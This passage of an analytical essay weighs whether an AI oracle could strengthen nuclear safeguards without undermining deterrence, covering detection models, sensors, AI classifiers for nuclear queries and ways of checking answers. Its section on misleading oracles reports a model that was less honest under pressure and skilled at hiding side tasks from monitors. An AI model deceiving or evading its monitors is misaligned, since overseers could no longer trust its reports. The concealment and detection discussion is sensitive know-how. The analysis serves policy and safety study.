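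### The same equations with a defence-first oracle

If AI instead grows fast and an oracle's answers raise *D* to 120 in year 1, with *κ* at 0.6, the equations give about 0.11 undetected attempts in ten years, compared with 0.39 under the large upgrades. If states also respond to the gap, the figures are about 0.12 with the oracle's answers and 0.90 with the large upgrades.

Nearly all of the remaining 0.11 arises after the fourth year. By then *P* has almost reached its own ceiling of 120, the two scores are level, and 45 per cent of attempts escape. The result therefore depends heavily on where detection ends up relative to that ceiling:

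| Case, with fast growth | Undetected attempts in ten years |
|---|---|
| *D* rises to 110 in year 1 | 0.30 |
| *D* rises to 120 in year 1 | 0.11 |
| *D* rises to 130 in year 1 | 0.002 |
| *D* rises to 120 in year 3 | 0.20 |
| *D* rises to 120 in year 1, but the same answers raise the ceiling on *P* to 130 | 0.29 |

A defence-first oracle could therefore succeed where the large upgrades fail, but only if it makes detection at least as good as concealment can ever become. The last row shows how much of the gain disappears if the answers help both sides. Because the scores have no units, nobody can say whether excellent detectors would score 110 or 130. Physics also limits detection, and the case for a low score is strongest for small enrichment plants, which give off so little to detect. Inspectors would also have to be using the new methods by year 1, and they have usually taken far longer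 to adopt anything new.

### What happens when both sides invest more

The sudden change between 110 and 130 comes partly from the shape of the formula, but independent research also gives a reason to expect half-measures to do little. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) find that when attackers and defenders both increase their efforts, the increase favours the attacker at first and the defender later in several kinds of conflict.

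Their simplest example is a computer program with *N* hidden flaws. An attacker finds *A* of them, and a defender independently finds and repairs *D*. As long as neither has found them all, the expected number left for the attacker is

*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

With ten flaws and equal effort, the attacker has on average 1.6 usable flaws when each side has found two, 2.5 when each has found five, 0.9 when each has found nine, and none when each has found all ten. An army defending a border is in a similar position. If it is too small to hold the whole line, the attacker concentrates on a gap, as Germany did in 1940 where France's Maginot Line ended. If both armies are large enough, no gaps remain.

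Garfinkel and Dafoe list four conditions that together produce this pattern: the defender wins wherever its cover is complete, enough investment covers everything, less investment leaves gaps, and the attacker needs only a gap or two to succeed. Secret nuclear programmes seem to meet the last two, because present safeguards leave some routes to a bomb open and a state needs only one. Complete cover might be achievable, because the number of practical routes to plutonium or highly enriched uranium is limited.

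The condition that the defender wins wherever it has cover is the doubtful one. A software company can repair a flaw within days, but an inspectorate that learns of a gap may need years, and the consent of the government concerned, to close it. Until it does, discoveries by either side mainly help the hider. By this reasoning, a handful of defensive answers could leave inspectors worse off than having none, but a nearly complete set would leave them much better off.

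Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that defenders benefit if both sides search with similar automated tools, because the two sides will tend to find the same flaws, leaving the attacker fewer that the defender has missed. Governments that use similar AI models might likewise think of similar ways to hide a plant. An oracle's list of every way to hide one would bring inspectors closest to complete coverage, but it would also be the answer that did the most harm if it leaked.

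A more general argument is that the balance between attack and defence seldom moves far for long. Computing has become millions of times cheaper since the 1970s, yet neither hackers nor their opponents have won. The share of people killed in wars has varied widely since 1400, with little long-run trend. One explanation is that nearly every attacker also has something to defend, so a new technology both helps and hurts the same people.

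War deaths are a poor measure because they depend on how often governments fight as well as on their weapons. Cannon did end the castle's usefulness as a defence. The explanation also fits some nuclear rivalries better than others. Russia and the United States each hide submarines and look for the other's, so a technology that makes hiding easier helps and hurts both. The IAEA has no secret plants of its own, and a government with a secret plant is usually not looking for anybody else's. If hiding became easier, the inspectors would therefore lose ground and gain nothing in return.

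### Arsenals that depend on hiding

Among states that already have nuclear weapons, better detection can itself be dangerous, because deterrence depends on each side's ability to strike back. That requires some of a country's weapons to survive a first strike. Governments make this more likely by reinforcing silos, moving and hiding weapons, and having many of them.

Lieber and Press argue that technology is wearing down the first two of these protections. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, their Belfer Center summary of their 2017 article, estimates that one warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and would have about a 90 per cent chance now. If the shots are independent, an attacker needed 49 warheads in 1985 to be 99 per cent sure of destroying one silo, and needs two today. Concealment has weakened too. The American-led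 coalition had great difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, but a similar coalition today would have better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors.

Lieber and Press therefore conclude that further cuts in nuclear weapons could be dangerous, because they would leave fewer targets for an attacker to destroy while conventional weapons and sensors improve. They also expect the gap between strong and weak nuclear states to widen, with the most powerful countries able to protect their own weapons and threaten those of others, while countries with small arsenals struggle to keep theirs safe.

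The best-known objection appears in *New Era or New Error?*, an exchange of letters in the same journal, where Snyder and Pelopidas (2019) reply that the original article gives no valid technical basis for thinking American submarines are vulnerable. The criticism is fair, but it concerns the strongest submarine force in the world and is less reassuring for a country that relies on missiles carried on trucks.

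*Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) is the most useful assessment of the sensors. Ordinary satellite cameras need daylight and fairly clear skies, which occur together over land about 30 per cent of the time. In 2021, four American bases for nuclear submarines and bombers would all have been visible at once for only 64 hours. Cameras alone therefore cannot support a surprise attack on an entire arsenal.

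Radar works at night and through cloud, but constant radar coverage has been very expensive. A 2007 US Congressional Budget Office study implied that watching a given area 75 per cent of the time at one-metre resolution would take 88 satellites at about $1 billion each. Commercial radar satellites now cost $5 million to $10 million, but each surveys roughly a hundredth as much ground per orbit as one in the study. Matching the 88 would therefore take about 8,800 commercial satellites, at a total cost of $44 billion to $88 billion, which is at best about half the cost of the original 88.

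Submarines are even harder to find. A fast submarine near the surface raises waves of 10 to 20 cm, which a radar satellite might detect if its operators already knew where to look. A submarine travelling at five knots at a depth of 100 m raises no detectable waves.

Mobile missiles can hide among other vehicles. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a missile launcher that looked like an ordinary articulated lorry. Hundreds of thousands of ordinary lorries of this kind were on Soviet roads. Fetter and Sankaran add that a government will probably not use all its tricks in peacetime exercises, so an attacker could not be sure that its tracking software would work in a real attack.

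### What AI might change

Several recent papers argue that AI will overcome these difficulties. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that AI-based intelligence gathering could reveal the positions of warheads, missiles and submarines. Every nuclear power would then have to assume that a surprise attack might destroy its weapons, and would move closer to hair-trigger alert.

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, bases the same worry on cost. He thinks arsenals have stayed safe because attacking all of them at once was too expensive. By the mid-2030s, he thinks, AI could cut the cost of military equipment tenfold for the leading country, while rivals with weaker AI would still pay the old price for every new silo. The leader could then afford radar and laser satellites to search the oceans, underwater drones to follow whatever the satellites find, and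 tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit.

Pimpale's own figures support a smaller saving. He uses the accounts of two American rocket companies, where research and development make up 28 to 48 per cent of spending, administration about a fifth, and production 31 to 51 per cent. If AI made research, development and administration free, the remaining costs would be a half to a third of the original. The saving could be larger, because some production spending pays for office work, and many components are expensive mainly because companies spread their design costs over few units. But a tenfold cut would require AI to remove most of the production cost too. Pimpale is also more optimistic about detecting submarine wakes than Fetter and Sankaran's wave heights justify.

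In an interview that 80,000 Hours published in March 2026, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who study technology and national security, explained why they expect nuclear deterrence to survive. An attacker has to find every submarine and every mobile launcher at the same moment, because a single missed submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. An attacker with a 95 per cent chance of finding and destroying each of ten submarines would destroy all ten only 60 per cent of the time. Navies can also use decoys, for instance by playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. A leader who heard that an AI system had located every enemy weapon would also have to decide whether to believe it.

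AI may help deception more than detection. According to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, the strategist Edward Geist thinks AI could become a "fog of war machine" that protects deterrence by making the battlefield harder to interpret. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point describes underwater drones that imitate the behaviour of a missile submarine and false images inserted into satellite feeds. According to the article, decisive leads on either side are likely to be brief and hard to recognise while they last.

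Brief leads have occurred before. From the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy could often track Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that such leads could occur again, and that a very sudden advance in AI would weaken much of their argument, which depends on the other side having time to respond.

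How long the other side needs depends on how it responds. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) of Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, point out that the first of a new class of American missile submarines, formally begun in 2020, should be finished in 2031, and that even modest changes to a warhead usually take ten years. If AI found a weakness in a submarine's design, the navy could not replace the submarines before a rival used it. Decoys and new patrol routes take much less time, so they would probably end the rival's advantage first.

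An oracle asked for "nuclear detection" could produce the sudden advance that the sceptics set aside. The oracle's owner would have a reason to keep that answer secret, and rivals, unsure whether it existed, could reasonably fear the worst.

### Missile defence

The worry that a missile shield would weaken deterrence is older than Reagan's proposal. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, says this worry led the United States and the Soviet Union to limit anti-missile systems in 1972.

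A formula that Garfinkel and Dafoe take from the military literature shows why they worried. If the defender spreads *D* interceptors evenly over *A* missiles, and each interceptor stops its target with probability *p*, the expected number of missiles that get past is

*A* × (1 − *p*)^(*D*/*A*)

If 200 interceptors, each with a *p* of 70 per cent, faced 200 missiles, they would let 60 through, far too many for useful protection in a nuclear war. But if the shield's owner struck first and destroyed 90 per cent of the missiles, it could aim ten interceptors at each of the 20 left, and the chance that even one got through would be about 1 in 8,000. This assumes that interceptors fail independently and that decoys don't fool them, and neither is likely to hold in practice. Even so, rivals know that a shield nearly useless against a full attack can be valuable to a country that attacks first.

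The same formula suggests that a race between missiles and interceptors favours missiles. If both sides double their numbers, twice as many missiles get through. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that more interceptors would ever reverse this, because enough interceptors would get in one another's way. The ability to retaliate is therefore fairly secure as long as both sides pay similar prices. But Pimpale worries that an AI leader could add interceptors more cheaply than its rival adds missiles.

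The United States has already begun a large missile-defence programme called Golden Dome. The Modern War Institute article warns that rivals worried about such systems may automate their retaliation. North Korea said in 2022 that it would launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system.

A partial move towards defence may also be worse than none. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* presents a model in which two states choose how much to arm and whether to attack. States do best when defence has a large advantage. They do worst when neither offence nor defence has a large advantage, because they need expensive armies to deter each other and the wars they do fight are large. They do better when offence has a large advantage, because wars then tend to be short and do little damage. That would not be true of a nuclear war,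 so the model applies only loosely to missiles, but it is still a reason not to assume that each step towards defence makes everyone a little safer.

### Sensors that watch material and sensors that find weapons

Only some of the technologies an oracle's holders might ask for pose these dangers to any real degree. An instrument that measures plutonium at a reprocessing plant is of no use to an attacker, and an antineutrino detector beside a reactor is nearly as harmless. A nuclear submarine's reactor also gives off antineutrinos, but the submarine would have moved on long before even a thousand-tonne detector picked it up. The Modern War Institute article lists neutrinos from missile exhausts among the signals that advanced AI might exploit, but rocket fuel burns chemically and gives off practically none.

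| Technology | What it needs in order to work | Use against another country's arsenal |
|---|---|---|
| More exact plutonium accounts | Access to a declared plant | Almost none |
| Antineutrino detector beside a reactor | Days or weeks close to a fixed source | Almost none |
| Comparison of warheads | An owner who presents the warhead | Little, if the test keeps the design secret |
| Satellite pictures of buildings | A clear view every few days | Some, because they also show bases and airfields |
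| Constant radar coverage | Hundreds or thousands of satellites | Could follow mobile missiles |
| Networks of ocean sensors | Cover over millions of square kilometres | Could find submarines |

Satellites are the difficult case because, as Fetter and Sankaran note, governments use the same ones to check arms control agreements and to plan attacks. Better images make it easier to count weapons and harder to launch a surprise attack, which can calm a rivalry, but they also expose weapons that are safe only while their locations are secret.

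The two uses differ mainly in how often they need new images. A secret enrichment plant takes months or years to build, and one commercial fleet of more than 150 small satellites already photographs the whole Earth every day at four-metre resolution, which is often enough to notice a construction site. An attacker targeting a missile truck needs a location that is no more than minutes old. Inspectors could therefore gain a great deal from sharper images and better software without more frequent images. Even occasional images carry some risk in a crisis, because a government that saw its rival preparing to move missiles out of their bases might be tempted to strike before they left.

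The large upgrades in Allison and Herzog's model could include fleets of heat-sensing satellites and particle detectors that work worldwide. Their equations treat every point of *D* the same, whether it comes from better accounting at a declared plant or from a satellite fleet that also watches Russia's missile trucks. But the two would affect relations between nuclear-armed states very differently.

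Who owns a sensor matters as much as what type it is. Instruments at declared plants report to the IAEA, and nearly every member state benefits when they work. Satellite fleets and ocean sensors belong to a few governments and companies, and those governments' allies may want the same systems. South Korea, which has no nuclear weapons, already plans to use conventional weapons against the North's missiles if war comes, and the Modern War Institute article discusses how better South Korean tracking would affect a crisis on the peninsula. Most governments would welcome a sensor that helped South Korea find a secret enrichment plant. If it could also track North Korea's mobile launchers, the North would have a reason to fire its missiles early.

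## Whether questions can be sorted and answers checked

The holders of an oracle could avoid many of the dangers to deterrence by asking only for instruments that monitor nuclear material. To do that, they would need to know what an answer will contain before they ask the question, and then be able to tell from the answer whether it is true.

Policy discussions about today's AI already include something like a defence-first order. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), which followed a February 2026 roundtable of more than 60 specialists, lists the option of giving priority to uses that lower risk, such as narrow monitoring tasks and support for verification, while keeping the same systems out of more sensitive decisions. These are broad categories, but the holders of an oracle would have to judge individual questions, which can differ greatly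 within one category.

### Five sample questions

Questions about reactor monitoring are the easiest to separate from weapons knowledge. The holders might ask how to build a one-tonne antineutrino detector that works above ground 25 m from a reactor. A good answer draws on particle physics, the chemistry of scintillators and data on how fission fragments decay. The only weapons-related figure it needs is the IAEA's published "significant quantity" of plutonium, 8 kg.

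One accounting question is how to give every instrument in a reprocessing plant the same bias. The answer combines analytical chemistry with statistics. It has to describe the solution in each tank, which reveals something about how plants separate plutonium, but the plant's operator already knows that. A small change of wording makes the question dangerous. People who design safeguards also need to ask where 8 kg of plutonium could leave the plant unnoticed. That question involves the same instruments and statistics, but its answer is a plan for diversion.

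The question of how an inspector can recognise a real warhead cannot be separated from weapon design. A warhead differs from a good dummy in its materials, their amounts and their arrangement, so a test that rejected every dummy would have to specify which of these features a weapon needs. Most governments lack that design knowledge. The oracle's holders could instead ask how to show that two sealed objects are identical. Answering that requires only the physics of radiation and the mathematics of proof, but inspectors would still have to find a genuine warhead for the comparison.

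Fuel questions can be sorted in a similar way. Finding a denser alloy for research reactors is a metallurgy problem, but setting a safe enrichment limit, as in the dispute over HALEU, depends on calculations about weapons.

The holders might ask what a sensor 10 km away could detect from a small hidden enrichment plant. The answer needs a detailed account of how such a plant runs and what it releases. That account requires no knowledge of bomb design, but it would still help a state build or hide a plant.

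Sorting by subject would therefore fail, because every subject except reactor monitoring contains both safe and dangerous questions. Sorting one question at a time could also miss dangers, because several harmless answers could add up to something useful to an attacker, so reviewers would have to judge the whole series. Case Lackner and Kara (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, summarise workshops between AI developers and nuclear security experts, who worried most that a model could combine large amounts of public information into something useful to an attacker. The experts also thought a model might help fill in the blacked-out parts of public documents. If so, removing the sensitive parts of a design before publishing it protects less than it used to.

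The workshops dealt with theft and sabotage. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, co-organised them, and its *Research Update* (2026) reports that it is hard to identify nuclear knowledge that is harmful in isolation, because a malicious actor mainly lacks material. That is reassuring about thieves, but a government with its own enrichment plant can make the material and may lack the knowledge instead.

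### A classifier for nuclear conversations

AI companies already have to sort nuclear questions, and the best-documented attempt comes from Anthropic. For a year, NNSA staff tried to get dangerous answers from the company's Claude models in a secure environment. The agency then gave the company a list of signs that distinguish conversations about developing weapons from those about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a secrecy level that let Anthropic's staff use it. In August 2025 the company announced that it had turned the list into a classifier that labels each conversation as concerning or harmless.

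Testing the classifier was awkward because the NNSA could not share its secrets and Anthropic wanted to protect its users' conversations. Anthropic therefore used examples from the agency to generate artificial prompts, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The NNSA checked the classifier's labels, then Anthropic refined the classifier and repeated the cycle. In the reported test, the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the weapons queries, flagged no harmless ones, and labelled 96.2 per cent of all prompts correctly.

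Every error the classifier made was a missed weapons query, so the 3.8 per cent of prompts it got wrong were also the 5.2 per cent of weapons queries it missed. Weapons queries therefore made up about 73 per cent of the test. If there were 300 prompts, about 219 were weapons queries, of which the classifier missed 11, and about 81 were harmless. It raised no false alarms on the harmless prompts, but 81 prompts are too few to show that false alarms are rare. The sample shows with 95 per cent confidence only that the false-alarm rate is below about 3.6 per cent.

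In real use, harmless conversations vastly outnumber dangerous ones. If 100 of a million conversations about nuclear subjects were dangerous, and the false-alarm rate were 1 per cent, the classifier would flag about 95 dangerous conversations and 10,000 harmless ones. When Anthropic ran the classifier on a share of Claude's traffic, events in the Middle East had people discussing nuclear weapons, and it flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A second step, in which an AI system summarises many flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic staff who did not know it was running.

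An oracle with a few trusted users would receive far fewer questions, and people could read every one. False alarms would then matter less than misses. If a classifier misses 5.2 per cent of dangerous questions and the users unwittingly ask 20 of them, the chance that at least one gets through is about 66 per cent. The NNSA's signs describe dangers the agency already knows about. An oracle might answer an innocent question with a new route to a bomb that matches none of those signs, so a filter would have to examine the answers as well.

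### Filters in 2026

Most of the companies' more recent work on filters has concerned biology, chemistry and computer security. The risk categories in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) are cybersecurity, biological and chemical risk, and AI's ability to improve itself. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* describes how the company sorts requests. A fast classifier scans every conversation. In the larger models, a second classifier monitors the model's internal activity and can pause an answer while another model decides whether to release it. Suspicious behaviour can lead to an automated review of a user's other conversations, and sometimes a human review.

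Amazon groups nuclear weapons with chemical, biological and radiological ones, but its test of hazardous knowledge in *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) consisted of 1,273 multiple-choice questions about biology and 408 about chemistry. Testing for nuclear knowledge lags partly because of secrecy. The Frontier Model Forum notes that companies cannot easily write realistic tests or set thresholds without details that governments classify.

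Even a good filter also has no effect on conversations it doesn't cover. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's biological classifiers did not cover conversations with its contractors for eleven months, until April 2026.

### The cost of blocking the wrong people

A safeguards analyst asks many of the questions a would-be violator would ask. Every calculation of the smallest detectable loss in a reprocessing plant also gives the largest loss likely to escape notice. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence, Proliferation Resistance, and Security by Design*, a webinar announcement, lists legitimate uses that would raise the same problem, including analysing proliferation risks and assessing reactor designs before anyone builds them. To find out whether a design resists misuse, an analyst has to ask how a state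 might misuse it.

Small error rates add up over long tasks. If an AI agent needs 300 steps to design an instrument and a filter wrongly stops 1 per cent of steps, the agent would finish without interruption only 5 per cent of the time. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 says that its cybersecurity filters will keep blocking some harmless uses because the company wants a wide safety margin. The blogger thezvi complained in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions sent users to a weaker model.

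Companies have begun to deal with this by giving vetted users a version with looser filters. Anthropic had such a programme for life scientists in September 2026 and planned one for cybersecurity. The card's introduction mentions none for nuclear safeguards. A programme for the IAEA's inspectors would be small and cheap, and it would usefully test whether people can sort nuclear questions by who is asking.

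### Giving answers to a few people first

If sorting the questions is unreliable, the holders could restrict who sees the answers. Inspectors are the obvious first recipients, because they need the methods and could apply them to stored samples and pictures before an evader adapts. But the IAEA recruits staff from its member states, and Iraq is said to have learned about routine inspections through such staff.

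National laboratories are better at keeping secrets and have the engineers to build instruments. Anthropic hopes to supply AI to researchers across the US Energy Department, which runs the country's weapons laboratories. These laboratories understand dangerous answers better than anyone, but they belong to one government, and that government designs nuclear weapons. Other countries would have reason to suspect it of keeping the most useful answers to itself.

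Partnerships between companies and governments can also break down quickly. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after a dispute over military uses. Salem (2026), in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, reported that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with the company, seven months after the two announced the classifier. Anthropic could keep running the classifier alone, but it would need the NNSA's help to keep the list of danger signs up to date.

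So far, companies and the US government have decided who gets access to new models. At the government's request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners and told the government who they were. In June 2026, PBS reported that the Trump administration had forced Anthropic to disable its newest models for security reasons that the company said the administration did not specify. Neither arrangement gives other countries a say, though an oracle's answers about detection would affect all of them.

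A wider body could choose instead. *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026) calls for a standing forum in which AI developers and outside security experts decide together which capabilities need limits. The proposal grew out of a conference of more than 100 experts at Asilomar in California. *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) sets out principles that the organisers themselves adopted on the basis of the discussions. That is reasonable for advice, but a body that decided which governments may learn a detection method would need a mandate from governments, and they would probably argue over its membership as they do over seats on the IAEA's board.

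### Delayed release and human review

Delaying publication avoids a permanent division between those who know a method and those who don't. The holders could publish it once inspectors had it running at an agreed number of sites. They would probably have to keep it secret for years until then. If 200 people know it and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking it in any year, the chance that it stays secret for five years is 37 per cent. Another AI system might also find the method in the meantime. If the inspectorate were slow to get the instruments ready, publication could be put off indefinitely.

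Human reviewers could read each answer before anyone else does and catch dangers that nobody foresaw in the question. Few people are qualified, however, because a reviewer has to know enough about weapons to recognise a dangerous detail, which usually requires access to classified information, and enough about AI to know how an answer might be wrong. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable said that AI developers and nuclear specialists do not yet share a language or assumptions. Experts can also miss dangers, as Soviet censors did when they approved Ufimtsev's work on radar.

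Reviewers who read an answer to check it also learn what it says. They could limit this by first asking the oracle for a short description of the kinds of information the answer contains, and deleting the answer unread if the description worried them. But this relies on the oracle to describe its own answer honestly.

### Oracles that may mislead

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom worried in 2012 about whether an oracle would answer honestly. They considered physical confinement and other limits on what an oracle can do, but treated the people who talk to it as a weak point, since a much more intelligent machine might persuade them to relax those limits.

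Armstrong's 2017 paper proposes two designs that remove the motive or the means for manipulation. A counterfactual oracle chooses each answer as if nobody would read it. Its makers keep some answers hidden, score them automatically once the truth is known, and reward the oracle only for those. The oracle gains nothing by influencing readers, but it can learn only from questions that will later have a definite answer, such as how many events a detector will record next month. A low-bandwidth oracle picks from a short list that people have written. If metallurgists ask which of 20 alloys will swell least in a reactor, the reply carries at most 4.3 bits, too little to convey a hidden design. The oracle could still pick a bad alloy, but only from the metallurgists' own list.

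Neither design would produce a detector nobody had imagined, and inventions like that are much of the reason for wanting an oracle. People might try to check open-ended answers by reading the system's reasoning, but the evidence from current models is mixed. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1, the version of its September model with looser filters, was less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it had finished a task. But it was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It was also among the best the company had tested at controlling what its written reasoning contained and at carrying out side tasks undetected. Anthropic took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

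Other AI systems could help check answers. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had two language models argue for opposite answers to questions about a text that the judge could not read. Human judges picked the right answer 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without help. The result is encouraging, but the debaters could quote the text to support their claims. Debaters arguing about a new detector would have no such text to quote until somebody had built the detector.

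Checking would also have to be strict, because bad proposals could outnumber good ones. The best agent in *FrontierPhysics* had a pass rate of 27.4 per cent. If the same share of designs were sound, and a checker accepted 95 per cent of those and 20 per cent of the faulty ones (both invented figures), more than a third of the accepted designs would be faulty.

### Testing what the oracle proposes

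Reactors are an unusually good test of antineutrino detectors, because operators shut them down for refuelling every year or two, and research reactors stop more often. Engineers could put the oracle's detector beside a reactor and compare its counts with the operator's log. A good detector would show a shutdown or restart within days. Testing whether it can measure plutonium would take a whole fuel cycle. If people chose the reactor and the dates at random after receiving the design, the oracle could not tailor it to a particular test. These tests could still miss a hidden switch of the kind that worries treaty negotiators, so engineers would do better to take the principle from the oracle and build the instrument from parts they understand.

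A statistical method for material accounting is easy to test for sensitivity. One team subtracts 8 kg of plutonium from some of a plant's records, at times it keeps secret, and another team runs the method on them. If the method finds all of 59 such losses, the teams can be 95 per cent confident that it detects at least 95 per cent of losses of that kind. The false alarm rate is harder to test, because showing that a weekly test raises a false alarm less than once in 1,000 weeks takes about 3,000 loss-free weeks without an alarm, or 58 years at a single plant. Simulated weeks can be used if their measurement errors resemble the real ones, but Tokai's operator could not specify its real errors. Technicians could calibrate the simulated errors by measuring solutions with a known plutonium content.

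Mathematical answers are the easiest to check. A computer can verify every step of a formal proof, even if the oracle that wrote it wanted to deceive. People would still have to confirm that the theorem describes the real warhead inspection. For example, a valid proof that an inspection protocol reveals nothing would not help if it assumed that the warhead was always positioned exactly.

Engineers cannot test fuel quickly, because they have to irradiate it for years. A claim that a fuel resists misuse is even harder to check, because it is true only if there is no easy way to extract the weapons-usable material. Specialists may fail to find a method that a better chemist or another oracle could find.

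Claims about hidden sites have the same weakness, because no test can include plants that nobody has found. Inspectors could try a sensor on declared enrichment plants, with the owners' permission, or on test sources that colleagues had hidden. They could also run image-searching software on old pictures of sites that later became known. Finding all of ten such sites would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the software finds at least 74 per cent of similar ones. The result would be even weaker evidence if the oracle had learned from those cases.

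| Question | Sensitive knowledge in a good answer | How people could check it | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector beside a declared reactor | Practically none | Switch the reactor off and on; compare with fuel records | Days, or a full fuel cycle for plutonium |
| Calibration and statistics for accounting | Some, already known to the operator | Known solutions; losses planted in records | Weeks or months |
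| Proof that two sealed objects match | Little | Computer check of the proof; tests on ordinary objects | Days for the proof, longer for the device |
| Recognising a real warhead | Weapon design | Only a state with warheads could try | No test covers every fake |
| Denser fuel below 20 per cent | Practically none | Irradiation and examination | Years |
| Sensor for hidden enrichment | How a plant runs and what it releases | Declared plants and hidden test sources | Months, but only for similar plants |

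Questions about detectors beside declared reactors, accounting methods and the mathematics of comparing warheads are separable, and their answers are fairly quick to check. Questions about a denser fuel for research reactors are also cleanly separable, and engineers can check the answers, given time. Questions about finding hidden sites are only partly separable and their answers only partly checkable, though this use would have mattered most in Iraq. Questions about recognising a warhead fail both tests, so the oracle's holders would do best never to ask them.
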